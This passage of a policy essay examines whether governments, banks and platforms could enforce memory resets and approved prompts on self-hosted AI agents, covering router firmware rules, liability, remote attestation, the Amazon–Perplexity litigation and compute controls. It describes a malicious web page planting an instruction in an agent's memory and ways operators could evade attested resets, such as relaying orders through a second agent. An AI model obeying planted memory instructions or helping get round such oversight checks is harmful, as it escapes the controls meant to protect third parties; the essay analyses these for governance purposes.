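The opposing view is that instructions to a machine are conduct. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented in *Bernstein*, called encryption source code "more like conduct than speech", because most people want to use it rather than discuss it. This argument fits the translator's AGENTS.md, which she may never show to anyone, better than it fitted Snuffle. Bernstein wrote Snuffle to explain an idea to other cryptographers, and it could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part.

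A state could try to use this difference by letting anyone publish any prompt and regulating only which prompts people run on agents that can spend money or execute code. A ban on running a few specific instructions, such as one to copy the agent onto strangers' computers, would have a much better chance in court than a requirement to get every prompt approved. But such a ban might add little, since breaking into other people's computers is already a crime.

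### How the FCC regulated home routers

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has already tried to control the software on a device people keep at home, the Wi-Fi router. A router is a radio transmitter, and its software sets its frequency and power. Manufacturers sell the same hardware worldwide, with a setting for each country's limits. According to CommLawBlog (2016), a blog by communications lawyers, some devices in the 5 GHz band began to interfere with airport weather radars. In some cases, and perhaps all, someone had illegally modified the device so that it no longer checked for radar.

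The FCC responded by regulating manufacturers. It already had a rule that resembles an approved prompt set. Under the eCFR's *Software defined radios* (2005), makers of certain radios must ensure that the radios load only approved software. In March 2014, the FCC also required manufacturers to secure the software in 5 GHz devices but let them choose how.

A year later, the FCC's *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2015) told manufacturers applying for approval to explain, among other things, how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". Firmware is the software built into a device, and DD-WRT is a free replacement that enthusiasts install to get extra features. Many of them took this to mean that the FCC wanted to ban it. They had practical reasons to object, since volunteers often fixed security flaws in routers that the manufacturers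 had stopped updating.

When the FCC proposed extending its software rules to more kinds of device, it received thousands of comments. In November 2015, an FCC official wrote that the agency had not meant to require a general block on open-source firmware. The digital-rights group EFF reported that the agency had narrowed its question to changes that would make a device break the radio rules.

By then, the router manufacturer TP-Link was preparing to block all outside firmware. TP-Link (2016) acknowledged that the rules protected only the radio settings and did not prohibit open-source software, but its new routers rejected even outside firmware that left those settings alone.

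On 1 August 2016, the FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link over routers with a user setting that let them exceed their approved power on certain channels, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. EFF and Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) places the fault in the 2.4 GHz band, while CommLawBlog says 5 GHz. TP-Link paid $200,000 and stopped selling the faulty units. It also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install third-party firmware.

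That last promise was unusual because no FCC rule required routers to accept outside software. Lawyers at CommLawBlog could not recall another settlement in which the FCC had imposed such a term on the basis of a general policy alone. TP-Link then said outside developers would have to show that their firmware could not reach the frequency and power controls. EFF worried that manufacturers would lock the radio's low-level firmware and that owners could then never fully control their routers.

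The new requirements applied to what manufacturers sold, and the FCC did not check people's homes for modified routers. It took the same approach in March 2026, when it barred approval of new foreign-made consumer routers on national security grounds. People could keep using the routers they had, and shops could keep selling models that were already approved (FCC (2026)).

#### Does an agent have a manufacturer?

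A router manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new model in the United States, and it can lock the radio controls before the product leaves the factory. Nobody has quite the same position with a home agent:

| Possible manufacturer | What it could lock | How a home operator could avoid the lock |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop's maker | The software the laptop starts with | Use another computer |
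| OpenClaw's foundation | The framework's defaults | Edit the code or use a fork |
| A model provider | Access to its own models | Switch to another provider or an open-weight model |
| The developer of an open-weight model | The model's training, before release | Retrain the model or choose another |
| A company that sells a ready-made agent device | The device's software, prompts and memory settings | Build an agent from separate parts |

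The company that sells a ready-made device is the closest match. A regulator could require it to include a working reset. This requirement might cover many people if home agents became ordinary appliances, but it would not cover the translator, who installed OpenClaw herself on a laptop she already owned.

The manufacturer would also have trouble deciding what to lock. A router's legal limits are a short list of frequencies and power levels, so the manufacturer can separate them from the rest of the software. TP-Link still blocked all outside firmware to protect a few radio settings. An agent's instructions have no such boundary, because a line about dinner and a line about sending money may sit in the same file. A company facing fines for unapproved prompts might stop its customers from editing any instructions.

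The FCC also had the advantage that an illegal router transmits a signal, which engineers can locate from the street. Nobody outside the house can detect a MEMORY.md that the translator should have deleted until the agent acts on it.

### Liability after harm

A legislature could instead leave the translator's files unregulated and make her pay if her agent harms someone. Negligence law already allows some claims of this kind. Suppose the agent reads a malicious web page in March and saves the note "Check this shop's stock page a hundred times a second." In May it starts following the note, the shop's website fails over a busy weekend, and the shop loses €20,000 in sales. The shop would have to show that the translator owed it a duty of care, that she was careless, and that her carelessness caused the loss. Courts in many countries restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial, so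 the shop might fail even with good evidence.

Anyone enforcing a legal duty would first have to find the person running the agent. If the agent used an online shop, the shop's server would have recorded the person's internet address, and a court could order the internet company to name the subscriber. If the agent ran on a rented server, the hosting company might have the person's payment details. A model provider's records would help less if the agent used a stolen API key.

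The shop would then need logs. OpenClaw's transcripts could show which page the agent read and when it saved the note, but they are on the translator's laptop. Courts can penalize people who destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but they are less likely to penalize someone who deleted everything on 1 April as part of a monthly routine. A compulsory reset that covered transcripts could therefore make liability harder to enforce. A law could require operators to keep logs where the agent cannot read them, and let courts presume carelessness if the logs are missing. Operators would then have a reason to keep logs even if nobody inspected them.

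The shop would also have to show what a careful operator would have done. If OpenClaw's developers had published a warning about the malicious page and a command to remove the note in April, the translator would have trouble explaining why she ignored the warning until May. Strict liability, under which she pays however careful she was, would spare the shop this part of the case, but it would also make her pay for an attack nobody could have foreseen. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in some AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

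Whether she would reset the agent to avoid liability depends on how dangerous the agent is. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a €20,000 loss, and a 30% chance that the victim finds her and wins a claim. Her expected cost is €6 a year. If she reset the agent monthly and spent 20 minutes each time restoring its useful knowledge, she would lose four hours a year, so she would probably accept the risk instead. If the agent could run any command and accepted messages from strangers, the yearly chance of an accident might be one in 20, and her expected cost would rise to €300. She would then have good reason to reduce the risk, although removing the agent's command-line access would probably protect her better than deleting its notes.

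Liability would most affect operators who have a known address and some savings to lose. Their home insurers might also refuse to cover an agent without basic safeguards. A teenager with no money has less to fear from a lawsuit, and a criminal who runs agents from another country on stolen API keys has already hidden their identity.

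## Can online services refuse agents that cannot prove how they are set up?

The translator can hide her agent's files from an inspector, but she can't hide the agent from the services it needs, such as her bank to pay bills and a clinic's website to book appointments. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* that banks, websites and other services could provide some oversight of agents that people run themselves. These services could act as "distributed enforcement mechanisms" by turning away agents that lack certain safeguards.

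The main safeguard they had in mind was an agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's requests. It shows that an agent is making the request, and possibly which one. An "agent card" could add details such as the underlying model, the tools and memory system, the user's goals for the agent, and the people responsible for it. A bank might accept only identifiers from sources it trusts. (China's proposed agent registry could supply labels of this kind.)

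Chan and colleagues did not propose memory resets or approved prompts, and they wanted more research before anyone adopted even the milder measures. But a service could add such requirements to its conditions. For example, the translator's bank might let an agent make payments only if its instruction files are on an approved list and its memory goes back no more than 30 days. If she ignored the rule, she would have to pay her bills by hand, and nobody would need to enter her home to enforce it.

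She could also write "memory reset on 1 June" on the agent card without resetting anything. Ordinary credentials don't solve this problem, so the bank would need evidence that she couldn't edit. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with.

### How a machine could prove what it loaded

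Remote attestation might provide that evidence. It is a hardware-signed statement to a distant party about which software a machine has loaded. It often relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's own operating system can't tamper with. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the general procedure, which the bank could apply like this:

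1. The bank compiles a list of hashes, one for each combination of framework version, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md that it accepts.
2. The agent's machine loads the framework and the two files into the TEE. The hardware hashes them as they load and combines the results into one value, called the measurement.
3. The bank sends a nonce, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce in a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware.
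5. The bank checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurement is on its list. If any check fails, it refuses the agent.

The nonce stops the translator from saving a good report in May and sending it again in June.

The measurement is typically the end of a hash chain. If the machine loads files *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it computes

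*m*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*m*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ H(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>)),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. Changing one letter of SOUL.md therefore changes every later value in the chain.

The bank could therefore detect a change that OpenClaw's maintainers can't. If the translator removed a compulsory reset from the source code, her altered copy would produce a different measurement, so the bank would refuse it.

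The bank would have to keep its list up to date. If it accepted five frameworks, ten recent versions of each and 20 sets of instruction files, it would need 1,000 hashes, one for each combination. A report that listed the framework and the instruction files separately would reduce this to 70 entries. Someone would still have to review each new version, and OpenClaw needs frequent security fixes. If the reviewers fell behind, operators would have to choose between using the bank and installing the latest fixes.

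### What the bank still wouldn't know

A valid report is evidence about how the machine started. It leaves most of the questions about memory open:

| Question | What a valid report establishes |
|---|---|
| Which framework and instruction files did the machine load? | The ones on the bank's list |
| What text did the agent receive afterwards? | Nothing |
| Did the operator keep the old memory elsewhere? | Nothing |
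| Is a second agent giving the orders? | Nothing |
| Does the approved software have a flaw? | Nothing |

Suppose the approved version of OpenClaw wipes the agent's memory on 1 June. On 2 June the translator pastes her saved notes into the chat. The framework treats them as an ordinary message, and the measurement doesn't change.

She could also avoid the reset by running two agents. Her usual one keeps its year of notes, and the approved one only deals with the bank. When the first agent decides to pay the plumber €400, it messages the second to do so. The bank sees an approved agent with a fresh memory carrying out its user's instruction. If popular services began to demand resets, somebody would probably publish an add-on that set this up automatically.

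Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They mention limiting the lifetimes of some agents, but note that a user could start another agent for the same purpose with the same inputs and memory. They suggest combining the logs of agents that continue one another's work. To do this, the bank would need logs from the translator's other agent, which she has kept away from the bank.

The bank could set a more modest and more useful requirement by accepting only a version of the framework that never loads MEMORY.md or USER.md during a banking session, in effect an attested ephemeral instance. If a malicious web page had planted an instruction in her agent's memory, that instruction would not reach the model making the payment unless she or another agent passed it on. This would protect a careful operator from accidents, but it wouldn't stop one who wanted to get around it.

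Another approach is to attest what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that checks whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer fit the job it has permission to do. AEGIS also looks for patterns across agents running on the same cluster, so it might notice two that work together. The cluster's owner can see all the agents running on it, whereas the bank sees only the requests it receives.

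### What researchers have built and measured

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) have already tried attestation on OpenClaw, in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They consider a user chatting with a stranger's bot on Telegram. The bot's developer says that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and responses, is switched on, but the user has no way to check.

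Their system puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program and runs it in a Nitro Enclave, a TEE that Amazon offers on its rented servers. The enclave measures the wrapper before the developer's agent loads. For each reply, the enclave signs a document containing the measurement and a hash covering both the user's message and the reply. The user can then confirm that the reply came from a program containing the guardrail.

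Jin and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer in three ways. They changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) and the reply shown to the user (100 trials). Verification caught every attempt. They also measured the overheads:

| | Ordinary server | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a reply (chat test) | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds |
| Screening with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
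| Producing the signed document | – | 0.10 seconds |
| Verifying it | – | 0.005 seconds |
| Server cost per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 |

In the tests, running in the enclave slowed the guardrail and the replies by 25% to 38%, which hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot. The price is a bigger obstacle. The enclave has to hold the whole system in working memory, so it needs a larger server, which would cost about $138 over a 30-day month instead of $7.50. A company might pay that to win customers' trust, but the translator probably wouldn't pay it for the convenience of having an agent settle her electricity bill.

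Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. A developer can also study the public guardrail code and build an agent that gets past it. The model ran outside the enclave, through a commercial API. An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave may also be able to bypass the guardrail. They therefore suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code, but OpenClaw's appeal depends largely on running commands.

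This design would not let a bank check that an agent uses an approved set of prompts, because it leaves the developer's prompts out of the measurement. It deliberately keeps them private because companies regard them as trade secrets. The bank would have to insist on moving SOUL.md and AGENTS.md into the measured part, and some businesses would object to showing the bank the text.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that measures more of the agent by including the model, any add-on weights and the prompts in the agent's attested identity. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine, isolated from each other, because starting a separate machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds. Bodea and colleagues report that it performs as well as an unprotected system. Omega also stores long-term memory in a form that the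 cloud company can't read, and keeps a tamper-evident log linking each output to the input and context that produced it.

That log could show an inspector what text an agent received after it started, which a start-up measurement can't. But it would contain the same private material that made inspecting a home laptop so intrusive. The protected storage is meant to keep memory safe from the cloud company, so it doesn't make an operator delete that memory.

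Omega is also designed to defend a customer against a dishonest cloud company, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware. That exclusion is a problem when the agent runs at home, because the translator would have the hardware on her desk if she wanted to cheat her bank. Many laptops have a security chip that can record which software started up, but she could still try to tamper with the machine. A bank that took attestation seriously might therefore accept only agents on rented servers, where the operator can't touch the processor.

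Some recent designs don't provide a signed proof. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, compares the hash of an agent's system prompt with the approved one before the model runs, and refuses any mismatch. The check runs in the same program as the agent, without a signature or any measurement of the underlying machine. If the request then passes to an agent at another organisation, nothing checks that agent. This is reasonable for a simulation, but a bank couldn't rely on it if the operator controlled the program.

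### Agents that use the ordinary website

The translator's agent might never ask the bank for special access, because it can open a browser, sign in with her password and click the same buttons she would. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest improving the tests that tell people from software, such as CAPTCHA puzzles, and requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They add that agents may learn to pass the tests or present fake or stolen documents, and that honest people would have to give up some privacy. These checks are even harder to enforce when the owner is willing to help, because she can solve the puzzle or show her passport herself and then hand the session to her agent.

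They also reply that an API made for agents is usually faster and more reliable than clicking through web pages, so many operators will accept some conditions to use it. That seems right if the condition is labelling the agent, because the operator loses nothing by it. But an operator asked to give up a year of the agent's memory might well prefer the slower website.

#### Amazon v. Perplexity

If an agent uses the website anyway, the service may go to court. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California anti-hacking statute. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise such products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send Amazon's website an identifying label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon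 recognise and block the assistant.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, following the 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) summarises that decision as letting a platform revoke an outside company's access even if the platform's users consent. Chesney's ruling appeared to let a website refuse any agent by telling the agent's developer to stay away, but a few days later the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

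The appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August, in the first federal appellate decision on agents and the anti-hacking law. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. The user's browser then contacts Amazon, and Cooley stresses that Perplexity's servers never do so directly. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court took "whoever" to mean a person and classed the assistant as a tool, so it concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

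In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading might have criminalised people who merely used an AI browser. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

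The court said that it was not creating a general legal regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable under contract or tort law. A more autonomous agent, or one that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers, could lead to a different result even under the anti-hacking law. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray give an example of a company enforcing such terms. After the data company hiQ won an important anti-hacking ruling against LinkedIn, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

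Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider and lost again on 10 September. Eleven days later, it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the district judge dismissed part of that complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

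A self-hosted agent fits the August reasoning even better than Comet does. OpenClaw contacts websites from the translator's laptop, so she is the one who accesses them. Its maintainers are even less involved than Perplexity was, which leaves her as the person to sue. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that ordinary people could face serious legal exposure if they had to check the terms of every site they visit, but he also sees why the law might back a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents. In practice, a shop would rarely sue a customer over a shopping agent when it could close the account.

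#### How Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops, books restaurants and handles email for its users. From 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

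Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. This text is much like the identifier Chan and colleagues proposed. Amazon also publishes a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner lists the programs to keep out. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* counted 101 entries in the file, 100 of which were instructions for a program to stay off the whole site. None could apply to Muse, because Meta had published no name for it. A robots.txt file also works only if the program obeys it. Meta had written that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity.

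Amazon blocked it anyway. Muse runs on virtual machines that Meta provides, so Amazon may have recognized it by their internet addresses. An OpenClaw agent on the translator's laptop would connect from the same address as her own browser, perhaps with the same saved login. Amazon could look for inhumanly fast clicking or limit the number of requests, but a slow agent that buys one kettle would be hard to detect. Such blocks therefore work better against a company with millions of users than against individuals who run their own agents.

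Amazon also had commercial reasons to block Muse. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* notes that Amazon has its own shopping agents and earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform. An operator refused by one shop can often go to another, just as one refused by a model provider can change models.

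Neither dispute involved memory or prompts. Amazon wanted to know whether an agent was present and whose it was. A service that has trouble finding that out is far from being able to check whether the agent has kept old notes.

### WhatsApp and the competition authorities

A service that refuses agents may also have to answer to competition authorities, especially if it has its own assistant. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to exclude companies whose main product was an AI assistant. The change applied to newcomers immediately, while existing services such as ChatGPT and Copilot had until 15 January 2026. Shops could still use AI to answer customers' questions. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app, and users in Turkey couldn't remove its icon, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access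 Restrictions*.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December. Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp in March for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee was high enough to keep them out. On 9 June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore access on the old terms until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). ChatGPT was available on WhatsApp again by July. The Turkish authority imposed a similar order.

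The Commission's reasoning would matter to any large platform that wanted to demand attestation. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a dominant company that has never given rivals access normally has to provide it only if they can't do without it. Authorities can more easily object when a company opens its service and later withdraws access. So a platform that required proof from the start would face less legal risk than one that let agents in for years and then told them to reset their memories.

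A technical justification may not be enough either. The Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A platform with a reset rule would probably need evidence that old memories caused harm, and would have to apply the rule to its own assistant. A small bank would have less to worry about, because these duties apply to dominant companies.

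### Would certification favour a few large companies?

Competition law might stop one platform from shutting out its rivals, but it offers less protection if hundreds of services independently decide to trust the same few suppliers. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, people would feel strong pressure to use agents from those companies. The companies might then keep excessive logs, either because a government demanded it or because they had gained influence over the regulator. They might neglect people with unusual needs, such as speakers of a language with little training data. And if most agents came from a few suppliers, a fault at one could affect much of the economy.

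*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes the big cloud companies' agent identity systems as proprietary, and says it remains unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another. Attestation would also make operators depend on the makers of trusted hardware. For example, an operator who used the Proof-of-Guardrail system would rely on Amazon to vouch for the agent, and Amazon has turned other companies' agents away from its own shop.

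Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, so that services could experiment with identifiers and learn where they help before any government made them compulsory. Open-source tools could let people add an identifier to their own agents without going through a large company. Chan and colleagues accept that voluntary standards would miss malicious users. Voluntary standards would miss even more users if they were used to enforce a memory rule, since many harmless users would also decline to take part.

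They also suggest free certification, on the model of Let's Encrypt. This non-profit automatically issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, and it helped make encryption normal on the web. The comparison works well for identifiers. Let's Encrypt can automate its work because it checks only that the applicant controls the web address, not whether the site is honest. A similar body could automatically confirm that an agent's identifier belongs to a particular key. It could perhaps also check attestation reports against a public list of approved software. But someone would have to decide which prompts belong on that list, and no automatic test could confirm that the operator had kept no copy of an old memory.

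Their most practical reply is to ask for proof only where a mistake could be very serious, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. They also consider business uses a higher priority than personal ones. A scientific platform of this kind could verify the human customer as well as the agent, and most of its customers are institutions that can afford $138 a month for a server.

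A service could also admit agents without proof and let the courts consider its absence. Chan and colleagues compare this with US health privacy law, under which regulators can reduce a fine if the organisation followed recognised security practices. Similarly, if the translator's agent crashed a shop's website, she might pay less in damages if she had been running an approved version. That would give her some reason to use one, at least for tasks that could hurt other people. Her agent could still order groceries without a certificate, and the supermarket wouldn't need to know how far back its memory went.

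## What do hardware controls and open-weight release show about enforcement?

A bank can refuse the translator's agent, but it can't find out what the agent remembers. Governments have more experience with the chips that models run on and the weights that some developers publish than with agent memory. Chips are probably the easiest part of an AI system to control, and published weights are among the hardest. A memory file is more like published weights than chips, but the ways it differs from weights also affect who could enforce a reset.

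### Why governments can control chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms, and they give four reasons.

Large amounts of compute are *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. GPT-4 was probably trained at a site with a capacity of more than 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also *concentrated*. TSMC makes most of the world's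 advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces.

Sastry and colleagues also score data and finished models on these four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

Memory files and prompts would do worse than anything in the table. A text file draws no power itself, and a home computer running a model might draw 500 watts, 1/200,000 of what a 100-megawatt data centre draws. That load would look to the electricity company like someone playing a video game.

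It is also hard to keep a file away from an operator. Sastry and colleagues point out that published information is very easy to copy and share again, even after its first host takes it down. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. With MEMORY.md, the problem arises even if the text is never published, because the person the rule is meant to bind has the file from the start.

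The length of a memory file is a poor measure of its risk, even though an inspector could measure the length exactly. Twice as many chips provide about twice as much computing, but "Ask before sending money" and "Never ask before sending money" have opposite meanings and differ by only one word. The text also comes from many sources, including operators, agents, and anyone whose web page or email an agent reads and saves.

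Trained models score high on supply chain concentration because few companies can develop the best ones. An agent needs a model to use its memory, and the model needs chips to run. An enforcer who can't see the memory might therefore look for the computing that the agent needs.

### How much computing does one agent need?

For every token a model reads or writes, it performs roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and those are the active ones.) Suppose an agent uses a model with 30 billion active parameters and processes a million tokens a day. Its daily computing is about

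2 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>6</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

The regulatory threshold is much higher than that. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model faces the strictest duties if its training took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A single agent would need about 170 million days, or roughly 457,000 years, to do that much computing.

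The formula leaves out the extra compute needed to relate the tokens in a long prompt to one another. Even if this made each agent need ten times as much compute, the threshold would still equal 17 million agent-days. The agent wouldn't stand out on a bill either. The cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 now costs around $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026).

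The amount of computing an operator uses also gives almost no clue about an agent's memory. A MEMORY.md of 3,000 characters would make up less than a tenth of OpenClaw's sample system prompt. Deleting it would slightly reduce the operator's computing use that day, but so would receiving fewer emails.

#### What a cloud company could notice

Large fleets of agents are another matter. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at most. Chips that generate text often run far below their maximum, so assume one-tenth of it:

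| Agents | Operations per day | H100 chips needed | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Less than 1% of one chip | 457,000 years |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 7 | 457 years |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 690 | 4.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 6,900 | 167 days |

A cloud company would certainly know that one customer was renting 690 chips, but it would probably take little interest in a customer renting seven. The 135,000 OpenClaw agents in The Next Web's April estimate would need about 940 chips if they all had this workload, but their many operators don't all buy computing from one company.

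Sastry and colleagues similarly expect compute controls to work less well for small deployments, though they expect the controls to still help identify who has the most capacity to run models. They consider regulating every deployment neither feasible nor desirable, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls, partly to protect privacy.

Even with the large fleet, the cloud company would learn only that the fleet exists. Sastry and colleagues suggest ways to monitor what chips are doing without revealing customers' secrets, which might distinguish training a model from running one. But a chip processes an old memory the same way as any other text, so this monitoring could not check for resets. The cloud company would have to ask the customer for evidence and threaten to switch off the servers. The threat could work because a customer using 690 chips would struggle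 to move its work elsewhere quickly. The customer is also likely to be a company with an address and staff, which a regulator could inspect directly.

### Who is renting the chips?

To find the operator of a large fleet, a regulator would need cloud companies to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security compared this with the "know your customer" checks in other industries. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted. The department does not seem to have finalised it since.

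BIS has since added narrower checks to its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some of those exports only if the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A broader rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, where the ban on sending those chips to China did not clearly apply.

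The November rule sets its threshold in "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million units to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At the rate assumed in the table, that many chips could run about 108,000 agents.

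The rule makes the supplier find out about the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to a restricted company.

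The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of these restrictions. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which has not become law.

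These checks establish who owns a customer and how much computing it uses. A regulator could use them to find the operators of very large agent fleets, but would need a separate rule about what those operators do with memory. The translator could rent a single chip in Dublin and stay far below the threshold.

#### Smuggled chips

Chips have all four properties that make control possible, and people still smuggle them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had illegally reached China. "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," he said (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed intermediaries in third countries and remote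 access as other ways around the controls (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The hearing focused on Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Huang told the senators that some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and a criminal investigation continues. Congress is considering two bills that would add export controls.

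The smuggling also makes it hard to count China's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates, one from the supply of chips and one from the compute that Chinese models need. Both came to roughly the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. The article treats this figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because it's unclear how many chips arrive illegally and how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

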